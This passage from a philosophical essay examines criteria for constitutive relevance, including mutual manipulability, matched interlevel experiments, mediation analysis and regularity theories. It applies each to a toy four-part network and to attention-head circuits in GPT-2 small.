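Baumgartner and Gebharter propose to treat repeated failure to find an intervention that changes the movement without changing the cells' activity as evidence of constitution. If the movement and the cells' activity were linked only by common causes, researchers who kept trying new ways of moving the plant should eventually find one that doesn't affect the cells' activity. If the cells' activity constitutes the movement, no such way exists. Under their criterion, a set {φ₁, …, φₙ} and ψ are fat-handed if and only if every intervention on ψ is a common cause of ψ and at least one φ in the set. They count the members of a set as constitutively relevant if and only if the set meets this criterion and its members also pass the test of mutual manipulability.

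This makes the case for constitution an inference to the best explanation. A common cause without constitution explains why ψ and the φs change together. Constitution explains both this and why every attempt to change ψ alone has failed. The criterion covers every intervention, so no finite series of experiments can prove that a set meets it, as Baumgartner and Gebharter acknowledge. They also do not claim that scientists use the word "constitution" the way their account does.

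Krickel doubts that scientists make such inferences, but her more damaging objection is that the criterion applies to a whole set and cannot identify individual constituents. Suppose every way of changing a car's driving affects at least one part in a set. If we add the windshield, the larger set still meets the criterion. Mutual manipulability was supposed to exclude irrelevant members, but the hammer blow changes the driving and the windshield together. For a circuit, then, the criterion could show that a list of heads is incomplete, if someone changed the behaviour without changing any head on the list, but it could not show that the list includes irrelevant heads.

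Romero's version, as Krickel reconstructs it, applies to individual parts and adds that every intervention on a constituent must also be an intervention on the whole. This excludes the windshield, because one can break it and the car will still drive. But it excludes too much, because different states of the parts can produce the same behaviour. Some changes to a real constituent, such as removing one of two healthy kidneys, therefore leave the whole unchanged.

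### Changing one part at each level

Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel try to limit how fat the hand may be. They arrange a system in levels, with the whole at the top, its direct parts on the next level down, the parts of those parts below them, and so on. An intervention on a part φ is horizontally surgical with respect to ψ if it meets three conditions:

1. It causes φ to change.
2. If it changes both φ and ψ, it changes them simultaneously.
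3. It is a direct cause of at most one behaviour on each level below ψ.

They claim that a single horizontally surgical intervention that changes both φ and ψ is enough to prove that φ is a constituent. They first suppose that φ is not a constituent. They assume that every change in a whole is accompanied by a simultaneous change in some constituent on every lower level, so a real constituent on φ's level, φ′, must change at the same moment as ψ and therefore as φ. They also assume that simultaneous changes cannot cause each other, so the intervention must have changed φ and φ′ directly and separately. But then it directly changed two behaviours on one level, so it was not horizontally surgical.

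Their example is an amplifier in which two transistors produce the gain and a heat sink cools one of them. Applying a voltage changes both the gain and the sink's temperature, but the sink warms up only because the transistor has already warmed up. The changes are therefore not simultaneous, and the sink doesn't qualify as part of the circuit. If a hammer smashes a transistor together with a second, disconnected heat sink, the changes are simultaneous, but the blow directly hits two parts on the same level, so this experiment doesn't count in favour of a heat sink either.

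Unlike the fat-handedness criterion, this test can be settled by one good experiment, but it is hard to know whether an experiment was good enough. Baumgartner and colleagues discuss a needle that pinches a rat's hippocampus and changes both its neurons and the oxygen in its blood vessels. A researcher who measured only the oxygen might wrongly believe that the needle had changed nothing else. This problem is much easier to avoid in a neural network, because the program overwrites exactly the numbers that the researcher specifies. However, whether the whole changes at the same time as the part depends on what the researcher counts as the whole.

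### Stages of the whole as causes and effects

Krickel thinks it is a mistake to represent ψ by a single variable, and her own proposal starts from that objection. Her example is a mouse in a Morris water maze, a pool of opaque liquid with a platform hidden under the surface. The mouse's navigation has stages. An experimenter puts it into the water, and it swims one way, turns, and eventually finds the platform. The activity of its hippocampus halfway through is part of the navigation, so it cannot be a cause or an effect of the whole. But it can be an effect of an earlier stage and a cause of a later one, because those stages occur at other times.

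On this account, φ is constitutively relevant to ψ if and only if three conditions hold:

1. φ is a spatial part of ψ and goes on during it.
2. Some stage of ψ is a cause of φ.
3. Some stage of ψ is an effect of φ.

To test the hippocampus, an experimenter could put the mouse into the pool at a different place and see whether hippocampal activity changes, then alter that activity and see whether the mouse takes longer to reach the platform. The stomach of a normal mouse would fail both tests. Constitution remains non-causal, but the evidence for it is two ordinary causal findings. Krickel still relies on Woodward's exemption, since each stage of the navigation has constituents of its own. This does not beg the question in the same way, because the exemption covers the parts of that stage and not the later activity under test.

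A component active at the start of a process seems to have no earlier stage to cause it, and one active at the end seems to have no later stage to affect. Krickel answers that one can divide the first or last stage further until there is an earlier or later one. In the discussion under Piccinini's post, she said that her account might not capture parts that move exactly in time with the whole, such as a car's wheels, which turn while the car moves.

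The proposal suits a transformer because a forward pass happens in stages. The early layers can affect a head in a middle layer, and that head can affect what the later layers compute. A researcher can change any one of these without having to change the entire forward pass at once.

### Choosing a behaviour that the components can cause

Whether the problem arises for a network depends on what we call its behaviour. Suppose first that the behaviour is the whole forward pass. In the four-part network, with Y = S × max(A, B), one can write this as a list of all the values:

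W = (x, A, B, C, S, Y)

When x is 1, W = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). W cannot change unless one of its entries does. A is one of those entries, so it does not cause W. Baumgartner and Gebharter's argument therefore applies in full, and nobody can change W and then see whether the change spreads to A.

The bottom-up half of the test becomes useless as well, because any change to a component is automatically a change to W. Setting C to 0 gives

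W = (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1)

so C makes a difference to W, although it cannot influence the output. The same would be true of every attention head in GPT-2 small. All 144 would be constituents of the forward pass, whereas Wang and colleagues list only 26 for indirect object identification. Even a horizontally surgical intervention would give this result, since overwriting C changes one component and changes W at the same moment. The experiment merely repeats the decision to include C in the whole.

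Now suppose that "the behaviour" means the output Y, or in a language model the logits. Y has its own equation, which the program evaluates after A, B and S. If x is 1 and we overwrite Y with 0, the components all stay at 1. Since Y can change while the components stay the same, A is a cause of Y and not a part of it. Changing A and recording Y is an ordinary causal experiment, which can satisfy all of Woodward's conditions. Attention heads are likewise causes of the logits and not parts of them, because the model computes the logits only after its last layer.

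Even with this choice, CR2 fails in its original form. Overwriting Y leaves A unchanged because the computation runs only forwards, so if Y stands in for the whole, every component fails CR2. The top-down experiment must instead start at the input, as in Craver and colleagues' matched interlevel experiments. Weinberger (2017), in *Mechanisms Without Mechanistic Explanation*, argues that if components are only causal intermediaries between an input and an output, there is no distinctive kind of explanation between levels. He still thinks such intermediaries are explanatory, because knowing them tells us under what conditions the input will continue to bring about the output. Someone deciding whether to list an attention head needs this kind of information.

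Researchers can run into the original problem again if they treat a group of components as a single unit. For example, they can replace the outputs of all four S-Inhibition Heads together and measure the logits to test what the group causes. They can't use the same replacement to test whether the group affects one of its own members, because changing the group means changing at least one member. The same is true of a layer's total attention output and the heads whose outputs add up to it. Ablating a head may also be fat-handed towards the features it carries, since it can change several of them at once. Researchers can avoid these problems by checking that neither component contains the other before testing whether one causes a change in the other.

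## Restating the test in terms of inputs and outputs

CR2 fails because nobody can change a whole and then see whether the change spreads to one of its parts. But an experimenter who taps a worm's head triggers the reflex rather than acting on the whole of it. Several philosophers have therefore rebuilt the test by treating the phenomenon as a process that runs from an input to an output, and looking for components that lie causally between the two.

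### Splitting the phenomenon in two

Weinberger traces the trouble to an ambiguity in the phrase "an intervention on ψ". If ψ is a rat running through a maze, the phrase could mean putting the rat at the start or interfering with it later. These are different experiments, since a rat that starts a maze may not finish it. The philosopher Totte Harinen removed the ambiguity by replacing ψ with two variables, ψin for the input and ψout for the output. In a top-down experiment, one changes ψin and records φ, and in a bottom-up experiment, one changes φ and records ψout. Since φ is not part of ψin or ψout, both changes can be ideal interventions.

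Harinen concluded that constitutive relevance is itself a causal relation. Prychitko (2019), in *The Causal Situationist Account of Constitutive Relevance*, wanted to keep three of Craver's claims together: that experiments between levels establish constitutive relevance, that these experiments are interventions, and that a mechanism and its components do not cause each other. Craver and colleagues drew on both proposals in 2021. To the three structures that Baumgartner and Gebharter had considered, they added a fourth:

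I → ψin → … → φ → … → ψout

No arrow here joins the whole to one of its parts. The whole, ψ, is the entire process from the input, ψin, to the output, ψout, and φ is one stage of it. The input and output lie outside the process, so neither is at a higher or lower level than φ. Craver and colleagues also drop the old condition that the component be a part of the whole, which is trivially true if the whole is everything involved in getting from the input to the output.

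### Matched interlevel experiments

The new criterion is called matched interlevel experiments, or MIE. Four conditions are jointly sufficient to establish that φ is constitutively relevant to ψ:

1. CR1i (inhibition): when an experimenter brings about ψin while preventing or inhibiting φ, ψout changes or fails to occur.
2. CR1e (excitation): when an experimenter stimulates φ, ψout occurs.
3. CR2* (activation): when an experimenter brings about ψin and ψout occurs, φ occurs too.
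4. Matching: the activities stimulated or inhibited under CR1i and CR1e are of the same kind as those recorded under CR2*, and their values fall within overlapping ranges.

The first three conditions correspond to Craver's original inhibition, stimulation and activation experiments. The inhibition experiment now explicitly includes the input. The experimenter disables the ALML neuron, taps the worm's head and sees whether the worm still reverses. In the activation experiment, the experimenter taps the head and records from the neuron to test whether the tap causes it to fire, using a run without the tap as the control. For this reason, Craver and colleagues call it a half-truth that activation experiments are merely correlational, as scientists often describe them.

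Matching is the only condition with no counterpart in the original test. Suppose a neuron fires in oscillating bursts when a hair touches the worm's head. An experimenter then drives the same neuron at a steady 80 spikes a second, and the worm turns. This does not show that the bursts make the worm turn. A report that touch activates the neuron, and that activating the neuron makes the worm turn, would use "activate" for two different activities.

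The activities can also be of the same kind but differ in size. Brushing the worm's head with a hair makes ALML fire faster, and making ALML fire fast enough can poison and kill the cell. But the brushing cannot kill the cell, because it never raises the firing rate that far. Both causal claims are true, but they concern different firing rates, so they don't form a chain.

Craver and colleagues admit that Matching is vague, because they have no general account of when two activities are of the same kind or how much their values must overlap. Matching is easier to apply in a network, where a component's activity is a list of numbers that researchers can compare directly. But researchers can also set those numbers, so they can easily violate the condition by giving a head an output that no sentence would produce.

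### The second kidney and the bottom bracket

Craver and colleagues present MIE as sufficient for relevance but not necessary. One reason is that scientists can also use other kinds of evidence, such as the order in which events happen, or anatomical facts, such as that two neurons do not connect. Another is that MIE cannot detect some constituents.

A kidney, for example, normally fails CR1i because the other can do the work alone, so removing one changes nothing unless the system is under heavy strain. Craver and colleagues still regard both kidneys as part of the mechanism, since both are usually at work.

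The bicycle's bottom bracket fails for a different reason. It is a standing condition with no activity to stimulate, so it passes only CR1i. The spindle it holds would pass, because pushing the pedals turns the spindle, and turning the spindle directly drives the bicycle.

The four-part network, Y = S × max(A, B), contains both cases. A, B and C copy x, and S is fixed at 1. The input is x = 1 and the output is Y = 1. The test of CR1e has to use x = 0, because with x = 1 the output is already 1 and every component would seem to pass.

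| Component | CR1i: x = 1, component set to 0 | CR1e: x = 0, component set to 1 | CR2*: x switched from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Y stays at 1: fail | Y goes from 0 to 1: pass | A goes from 0 to 1: pass |
| B | Y stays at 1: fail | Y goes from 0 to 1: pass | B goes from 0 to 1: pass |
| C | Y stays at 1: fail | Y stays at 0: fail | C goes from 0 to 1: pass |
| S | Y goes from 1 to 0: pass | Y stays at 0: fail | S stays at 1: fail |

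S would pass CR2* on a literal reading, since it is on whenever the input and output are. But the experiment is meant to test whether the input changes the component, and Craver and colleagues say that the experiment does not detect standing conditions.

No component meets all the conditions, so MIE does not establish that any of them belongs to the circuit. Nor does it show which failures matter. A and B fail in the same way as the kidneys, S fails in the same way as the bracket, and C fails because it is irrelevant. The original test did better with A and B because stimulation alone was enough to pass it, whereas MIE also requires inhibition to work.

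The Negative Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small are a further difficulty for the test. Inhibiting one should increase the model's preference for the right name, which changes the output and so satisfies CR1i. But increasing its activity should reduce that preference, so the head fails CR1e as written. Craver and colleagues point out that Pearl has generalised these ideas beyond on-or-off variables. With a graded output such as the logit difference, a researcher can count a change in either direction as an effect.

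### Direct and indirect effects

If a component lies between the input and the output, some of the input's effect should pass through it. Craver and colleagues therefore describe constitutive relevance as a kind of causal mediation, and Pearl has given formulas for measuring mediation. Weinberger explains these formulas using the example of a drug that lowers cholesterol but also raises blood pressure. Its makers suspect that it works better in people with high blood pressure. Before developing a second drug to keep blood pressure down, they need to know whether the first would still work alongside it.

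Let Y(x, a) be the output when the input is x and the experimenter sets the component A to a. Let A(x) be the value A takes by itself when the input is x. For a change in the input from 0 to 1:

Total effect = Y(1, A(1)) − Y(0, A(0))

Natural direct effect = Y(1, A(0)) − Y(0, A(0))

Natural indirect effect = Y(0, A(1)) − Y(0, A(0))

To measure the direct effect, one changes the input but holds the component at its old value, so that the change can't act through the component. In the drug example, patients take the drug but keep the blood pressure they would have had without it. If the direct effect is zero, the drug works only by raising blood pressure, and the second drug would cancel the first. To measure the indirect effect, one leaves the input alone and gives the component the value it would have had after the change. For example, to find out whether closing a refrigerator door turns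 off the light by pressing a button, one can leave the door open and press the button. The effects are called "natural" because the component takes only values that the input would have given it.

In the four-part network, S is 1 and B copies x, so Y(x, a) = max(a, x). The effects for A are:

Total effect = max(1, 1) − max(0, 0) = 1

Natural direct effect = max(0, 1) − max(0, 0) = 1

Natural indirect effect = max(1, 0) − max(0, 0) = 1

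The direct and indirect effects add up to 2, but the total effect is only 1 because A and B interact. Each can switch the output on by itself, so the effect through A alone is 1 and the effect that bypasses A is also 1. When one is already on, turning on the other adds nothing. Direct and indirect effects need not sum to the total effect when the effect along one path depends on what happens along another. Weinberger warns that researchers often speak of "decomposing" a total effect into these two parts as if they always did.

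Pearl's correct decomposition uses a change in the opposite direction for one of the terms. The total effect of going from 0 to 1 equals the direct effect of going from 0 to 1 minus the indirect effect of going from 1 to 0. For A, the reverse indirect effect is

Y(1, A(0)) − Y(1, A(1)) = max(0, 1) − max(1, 1) = 0

and the sum comes out right, as 1 − 0 = 1.

The two indirect effects correspond to the two bottom-up experiments. The forward effect, 1, comes from switching A on when the input is off, as in CR1e. The reverse effect, 0, comes from switching A off when the input is on, as in CR1i. In work on language models, these procedures are called denoising and noising, respectively. A component with a backup can therefore have a large indirect effect in one direction and none in the other, and a researcher who measured only the reverse effect would miss A.

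B gives the same results as A. Both indirect effects are 0 for C, because C cannot influence the output, and for S, because the input does not change S. If we count a component as a mediator when its indirect effect is nonzero in at least one direction, A and B qualify and C and S do not. This classifies the components of this network better than MIE does. We can then tell S from C by setting each to 0, since only setting S to 0 will change the output.

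### What "causally between" could mean

Craver and colleagues think that MIE works because constitutive relevance simply is causal betweenness. An early definition of this relation came from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach in 1956. Roughly, an event B lies between A and C if two conditions hold:

P(C | B) > P(C | A)

P(C | A and B) = P(C | B)

That is, C is more probable given B than given A, and once we know that B happened, learning about A doesn't change the probability of C. Salmon objected that an intermediate event can make the outcome less likely. For example, a shot might go into the goal off the referee's head, although hitting the referee would normally keep the ball out. Craver and colleagues accept the objection and require a continuous process in which A helps to produce B and B helps to produce C. They leave open what production is, and treat the results of interventions as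 evidence for it.

Baumgartner and Casini find this unclear, and distinguish three things that "causally between" could mean.

It could mean that the component is on a path of arrows from the input to the output. MIE is enough to establish such a path, but so are two of its four conditions. CR2* establishes a path from the input to the component, and either CR1i or CR1e establishes one from the component to the output. Matching would be unnecessary, because a path exists even if the values that the input produces are not the ones that affect the output. Since Craver and colleagues insist on Matching, they probably mean something more.

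A path does not guarantee influence. Baumgartner and Casini give the example of finasteride, a drug that lowers testosterone. Suppose that hair grows only when testosterone falls below some threshold, and that the drug cannot lower it that far. There is then a path from the drug through testosterone to hair growth, but taking the drug never makes hair grow.

A path from input to output is even weaker evidence of circuit membership in a transformer, because the residual stream links almost every head to both the input and the logits. A few components have no path to the answer, such as a last-layer head at an early token position, whose output never reaches the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word. If a path were enough for membership, nearly all the other components would belong to nearly every circuit.

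### A component through which no influence passes

On the second reading, influence must travel along the path, meaning that in some circumstances a change in the input changes the component, and that same change in the component changes the output. Baumgartner and Casini argue that MIE does not guarantee this, and they construct a system that meets every condition of MIE even though no influence ever passes through the component.

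One can write a system of this kind with an input u, two components M and N, and an output V, all of them 0 or 1. N always copies u. The rest depends on background circumstances D, which the experimenter does not control:

| Background | Value of M | Output V |
|---|---|---|
| D = 1 | 1, whatever u is | M × N |
| D = 2 | 0, whatever u is | M |
| D = 3 | u | N |

Suppose the experimenter happens to do the inhibition experiment when D is 1. Setting u to 1 makes N = 1. M is already 1, so V = 1 × 1 = 1. Setting M to 0 makes V = 0 × 1 = 0, so CR1i holds. In the stimulation experiment, done when D is 2, setting M to 1 makes V = 1, so CR1e holds. The experimenter then changes u from 0 to 1 when D is 3. M goes from 0 to 1 and the output is 1, so CR2* holds. Matching also holds, because M has the same values, 0 and 1, in all three experiments.

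Yet the input never influences the output through M, because the two links the experimenter found never work in the same background. The input affects M only when D is 3, and M affects the output only when D is 1 or 2.

Baumgartner and Casini recommend a test that Woodward described, which philosophers call a test of contributing causation. The experimenter keeps the background stable, blocks every path except the one through the component, and checks whether changing the input still changes the output. To test M, the experimenter holds N at the value it had before the change in u. The output then stays the same in all three backgrounds, so M is not a constituent. To test N, the experimenter holds M at 0. Changing u still changes V when D is 3, so N is a constituent.

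Pearl's formulas lead to the same conclusion about M. The indirect effect through M is 0 in every background and in both directions, because either M(0) equals M(1) or V does not depend on M. The formulas avoid the mistake because each one describes a single set of circumstances and uses exactly the values that the input gives the component, whereas matching requires only that the ranges overlap.

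Biologists may not be able to hold the background stable, and often do not even know what it includes. In a neural network, the background is mostly the weights, which do not change between runs, and the rest of the prompt, which the researcher chooses. The counterexample is therefore less of a problem for networks, but a careless researcher could still reproduce it by recording a head on one set of sentences and ablating it on another. Using the same set for both is not enough. If a head responds to the names in some sentences and affects the output only in others, averages over the whole set will show both links even though no single sentence has both. To rule this out, the researcher has to measure the indirect effect on each sentence before averaging.

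Craver and colleagues define betweenness for particular events, such as one worm reversing once, and leave its extension to types of events for later work. But a circuit is supposed to account for a whole class of inputs. A head could carry influence on some sentences and not on others, so researchers also have to say on how many sentences it must do so to count as part of the circuit.

### Standing conditions as modulators

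No path or process runs from the pedals through the bottom bracket, because pedalling doesn't change the bracket. Since Craver and colleagues count it as a constituent anyway, Baumgartner and Casini consider a third reading of "between", on which a component might lie between input and output if it either carries influence from one to the other or modulates that influence. Oxygen, for example, modulates the effect of a burning match. The match starts a forest fire only if oxygen is present, but it does not cause the oxygen to be there.

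They argue that this reading is incoherent. To be causally between two things, a component must have a causal relation to both, and the bracket has one only to the motion. Craver and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the bracket is part of an event between the pedalling and the motion. But the weight of the frame and the friction of the tyres are also part of that event, and being part of it shows at most that the bracket is between the pedalling and the motion in space and time.

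The claim could be weakened so that a constituent is either causally between the input and the output or a standing condition of the process. Gravity, moderate temperatures and oxygen would then be constituents of almost everything. The natural way to exclude them is to admit only standing conditions that are parts of the bicycle. Baumgartner and Casini object that Craver and colleagues cannot do this, because they no longer define the phenomenon in terms of a whole object that acts, and they blamed such objects for the problems of the original test.

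This objection is much weaker for a network. The program determines the network's components, so we can exclude the computer's power supply without any theory of wholes. We use the whole only to decide which parts are candidates, so we also avoid the old problem, which came from trying to intervene on the behaviour of the whole.

But a network also has many standing conditions inside it. Every weight is one, and so could be any head whose output stays the same across the chosen sentences, provided that later components need that output. We can't tell from the full causal graph whether to list these along with the components that carry the influence. In the four-part network, the causal facts about S are clear, and the disagreement is only about what to call it.

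### Whether anything is left of constitution

Baumgartner and Casini also object that MIE abandons Craver's aim of treating constitution as something other than causation. In MIE, the component depends on the input and the output depends on the component, and both are ordinary causal relations between separate things. The phenomenon itself, the relation between input and output, is never manipulated. Tapping a worm's head changes only the input. Changing the relation would require something like rewiring the worm's brain or, in a network, changing the weights.

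Weinberger had already made this criticism of Harinen. If we call a whole causal chain X → Y → Z "C", then Y is a part of C, and C neither causes Y nor is caused by it. This apparently new kind of relation comes only from naming the chain, and the name explains nothing beyond what the arrows already explain. Weinberger argues that Harinen's account likewise loses nothing if we relabel ψin, φ and ψout as X, Y and Z, and that it gives no reason to think they are at different levels.

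Craver and colleagues can answer that they never intended ψ to be anything more than the organised activities of its components. This seems a reasonable view of mechanisms, but it means accepting Weinberger's main point, that causal relations provide the explanation. Baumgartner and Casini prefer to keep a non-causal relation, and propose defining a phenomenon's constituents as the parts from which none of its causes can separate it.

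The objection does not change which heads a researcher should list, because the experiments and their results are the same whatever we call the relation. It does affect what the researcher can claim about levels. Kistler argues that the recent criteria supply only part of the information needed for a model that shows both causal links and constitutive relations. For example, an attention head and the value vector it computes both lie between the input and the logits, and both could pass MIE. Those results would not show that the vector is part of what the head does. We already know this about a transformer from its program, but we would have to discover the equivalent fact about a brain.

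### Excluding a component

The most practical of Baumgartner and Casini's objections is that MIE cannot exclude anything, because failing some or all of its conditions doesn't show that a component is not a constituent. Craver used the original test to exclude the increase in blood flow during a mental task, but MIE gives no grounds for doing so. Some philosophers have used MIE to argue that objects outside the body, such as a wearable holographic device, can be part of a person's thinking. Baumgartner and Casini reply that MIE is biased towards this conclusion, since it could show that the device is a constituent but never that it isn't. Similarly, a researcher who relied on MIE alone could justify adding heads to a circuit but never leaving one out.

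This follows from MIE offering only a sufficient condition, so it is not a mistake. But anyone who wants to publish a complete circuit needs a further test. If membership requires that influence pass through a component, the test of contributing causation can provide one, because Baumgartner and Casini consider it both necessary and sufficient under ideal conditions. The test requires that we know all the paths, that our interventions change only their targets, and that the background stays stable. These requirements are hard to meet in biology, but a researcher can meet all three in a network.

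If we hold B at 0 in the four-part network and switch x from 0 to 1, A changes from 0 to 1 and changes the output, so A belongs to the circuit. B belongs by the same reasoning, and the test would treat the kidneys the same way. The test excludes C because it has no path to the output, and S because it has no path from the input, although one can still list S as a standing condition.

Ruling A out would have taken more experiments. With B held at 1, switching x makes no difference, so a researcher who stopped there would have wrongly excluded A. To exclude a component for certain, a researcher has to try every relevant setting of the others. There are only two in this example, but if each of the other 143 heads in GPT-2 small can be held at its value on either of two sentences, there are 2¹⁴³ combinations, or more than 10⁴³. Knowing the whole graph makes each of these experiments possible,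 but nobody could run them all, so unless a head has no path to the output, its exclusion will usually rest on a small sample of them.

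## Criteria that do without interventions on the whole

Matched interlevel experiments change the input to the whole instead of intervening on the whole itself. Some philosophers define constitution without interventions, by patterns such as which combinations of parts are enough for the phenomenon, or which causes the parts and the phenomenon share. These definitions avoid the fat-handedness argument, but applying them to a network still requires data on these patterns.

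### Mackie's INUS conditions

The oldest of these ideas comes from the philosopher J. L. Mackie's theory of causation. Couch, in *Mechanisms and Constitutive Relevance*, retells his example of a short circuit that burns down a house. The short circuit could not have done this alone, because a fire also needs oxygen and something to burn. Together these conditions were sufficient, but they were not necessary, since a lantern might have tipped over instead:

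Fire = (short circuit and oxygen and fuel) or (lantern and oxygen and fuel) or …

The conditions in each bracket are together enough for a fire, but those in the first bracket are not enough without the short circuit. Mackie called a condition like the short circuit an INUS condition, an *insufficient* but *non-redundant* part of an *unnecessary* but *sufficient* condition.

Couch likewise defines a relevant part as an insufficient but non-redundant part of a mechanism that is sufficient, but not necessary, for the capacity we want to explain. The eye's receptors are relevant to telling colours apart because the rest of the eye could not do it without them. Waste products floating in the eye are irrelevant because the mechanism would work just as well without them. Unlike Mackie's causes, a mechanism is present at the same time as the capacity, and Couch thinks it guarantees the capacity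 in a stronger sense than a cause guarantees its effect. He wanted such a definition because he took Craver's test to be only a way of gathering evidence of relevance, and Craver confirmed to him that this was the intention.

Jens Harbecke proposed a more formal regularity theory in *Mechanistic Constitution in Neurobiological Explanations* (2010). In a later statement of it, Harbecke says that an activity φ constitutes a phenomenon ψ if and only if:

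1. φ belongs to a minimally sufficient condition for ψ, which is a combination of activities that is enough for ψ but would not be enough if any of them were missing.
2. This combination is on a list of minimally sufficient conditions, at least one of which is present whenever ψ occurs, and no item on the list is superfluous.
3. When the activities in the combination occur together, they fill the same region of space and time as ψ.

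The second condition allows different mechanisms to produce the same phenomenon on different occasions. The third excludes ordinary causes, such as a lantern that starts a fire but is not part of it.

### Applying the regularity theory to the four-part network

In the network Y = S × max(A, B), the output Y comes after the components and is an effect of them, so it can't be the ψ of the third condition. Harbecke has a way around this. He points out that cognitive scientists can rarely observe a phenomenon directly and usually detect it by some effect, such as a person's behaviour. We can therefore let ψ be the components' joint state of delivering a 1, and treat Y as the sign that they have done so:

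ψ = S × max(A, B)

In ordinary runs there are only two cases. When x is 0, A, B, C and ψ are all 0, and when x is 1, they are all 1. As far as these data go, A, B and C are each enough for ψ. The list in the second condition needs only one of the three, and nothing in the data favours A over C. S is 1 in both cases, so it adds nothing to A and drops out as redundant. A researcher with only these runs could conclude that C is the network's single constituent.

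To do better, the researcher has to overwrite the components and produce every combination of their values. With four components there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations. C never makes a difference to ψ, so eight rows are enough to show the result:

| A | B | S | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
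| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A and S together are enough for ψ, but neither is enough alone, so they form a minimally sufficient condition. B and S form another. The combination of A, B and S is also sufficient, but not minimally, because we can delete A or B. The full list is

ψ = (A and S) or (B and S)

and both items have to stay, because each covers a row that the other misses. A, B and S are constituents, and C is not.

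This is a better result than matched interlevel experiments gave, since no component of the network passed all of those. A and B do not hide each other here, because Harbecke's definition allows a phenomenon to have alternative sufficient conditions. The definition does not mention interventions, but we needed them to apply it, because 14 of the 16 combinations never occur unless someone overwrites a component. However, these were interventions on parts, which nobody in the dispute considers impossible.

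The network also shows that Couch should have relied on his definition alone when he discussed kidneys. He answers the objection that a person could manage without one kidney by saying that the kidney was still necessary on the particular occasion, given how the filtering actually happened. This reply works if that kidney did the filtering while the other was idle. But when x is 1, A and B are both on, and nothing about the occasion makes either of them the one that was used. Neither is necessary, but both are INUS conditions because each belongs to a minimally sufficient condition.

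### Gathering the data for a regularity

Harbecke bases his method on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two situations that differ in only one respect. His example is a 2007 experiment in which Domes and colleagues gave people either the hormone oxytocin or a placebo through the nose. Forty-five minutes later, they scanned the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, to measure its response to emotional faces. Harbecke takes the difference between the groups as evidence that oxytocin partly constitutes the amygdala's activity. But the same difference would appear if oxytocin were an earlier cause of that activity. Only the third condition distinguishes constitution from causation, and the scans do not test it.

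Baumgartner and Casini object that this kind of comparison can never give clean evidence of constitution, because whatever changes a part and the whole together may have acted on each by a separate path. Harbecke replies that his method already excludes cases where a change to an irrelevant part coincides with a change in ψ. Since the constituents determine ψ, one of them must have changed too. The two situations then differ in more than the part under test, which breaks the rule that they be alike in every other relevant respect. The reply is valid, but it requires the experimenter to know that no other constituent changed. Harbecke admits that in practice such knowledge is only inductive, because a real experiment has too many possible confounders to control them all. In a neural network, the researcher can check for such changes by recording the other components.

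A more practical obstacle is that experimenters often can't vary the constituents in every combination. If one part causes another, switching off the first tends to switch off the second. Harbecke therefore tests only one "mechanism slice" at a time, a set of parts in which none is an effect of another. In an example with seven parts, some of which drive others, he divides the parts into several overlapping slices, tests each slice, and combines the results into one list of constituents.

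A transformer's layers already form slices, since attention heads in the same layer do not affect one another. If each of the 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 small can take either its normal value or its value on an altered sentence, the layer has 2¹² = 4,096 combinations. Testing all 12 layers separately therefore takes 12 × 4,096 = 49,152 runs for each sentence, far fewer than the 2¹⁴⁴ needed to test all 144 heads together. But later layers respond as usual while one layer is being tested, so a head will look redundant if a later head makes up for its loss. Reducing a head's output, a vector, to two possible values also discards most of what the head can do.

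The method may also add nothing to ordinary causal inference, since once we know all the causal links among the parts and to the output, we also know which parts are constituents. Harbecke concedes this but thinks scientists almost never have such complete causal knowledge. He adds that a constituent may be too fine-grained to count as a cause of a large-scale behaviour, in which case a search for the behaviour's causes would miss it. This may be true of molecules and social conformity, but it is hard to apply to a network, where the logits are numbers that the program computes directly from the numbers the components output. Baumgartner and Casini suspect that regularity theories are modelled too closely on causation to yield a distinctly non-causal relation, and they appear to be right about circuits. The theory is still useful for circuits because it provides a way to handle alternatives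 and redundant parts.

### The No De-Coupling theory

In 2017, Baumgartner and Casini, in *An Abductive Theory of Constitution*, turned the fat-handedness argument into a definition. If nobody can change a phenomenon without also changing some of its constituents, then this impossibility is what distinguishes constitution from causation. Their No De-Coupling theory, or NDC, improves on the fat-handedness criterion of Baumgartner and Gebharter, which could not keep irrelevant parts such as a car's windshield out of a set. It says that φ is a constituent of ψ if and only if there is a set of variables V, containing ψ and a smaller set Φ to which φ belongs, such that:

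1. Parthood: whenever the activities in Φ occur, they are part of an occurrence of ψ in space and time.
2. Coupling: nothing in V causes ψ without also changing some member of Φ by a separate path, which makes it a common cause of the two.
3. Minimality: if we remove any member of Φ, Coupling no longer holds.
4. No De-Coupling: Coupling continues to hold however many other variables we add to V.

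Minimality excludes the irrelevant parts. Suppose ψ is a car's cruising, and Φ contains the engine, the transmission, the wheels, the air conditioning and the ashtray. Starting the engine starts both the car and the air conditioning, and a crash may stop the car and bend the ashtray. But each of these events also changes the engine, so we can remove the air conditioning and the ashtray from Φ, and every cause of the cruising will still change something in Φ.

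The fourth condition uses the same inference to the best explanation as the fat-handedness criterion to separate constitution from coincidence. If the parts merely shared causes with the phenomenon, we should eventually find a cause that changes the phenomenon alone. Baumgartner and Casini therefore recommend varying the experiments as widely as possible. They give no general rule for when to stop, since this depends on the system and on how much is already known.

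The four-part network allows us to carry out the procedure in full. ψ is again S × max(A, B), and we look for the smallest sets that satisfy Coupling as we add causes of ψ one after another:

| Causes of ψ considered so far | Smallest coupled sets |
|---|---|
| the input x | {A}, {B}, {C} |
| also overwriting A and B together | {A}, {B} |
| also overwriting A alone and B alone | {A, B} |
| also overwriting S | {A, B, S} |

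The input changes A, B and C together with ψ, so {A}, {B} and {C} each pass at first. Overwriting A and B together can change ψ without changing C, which eliminates {C}. Overwriting A alone changes ψ without changing B when B is 0 and S is 1, so {B} fails. {A} fails because overwriting B alone can likewise change ψ without changing A. Overwriting C is not in the table because it never changes ψ.

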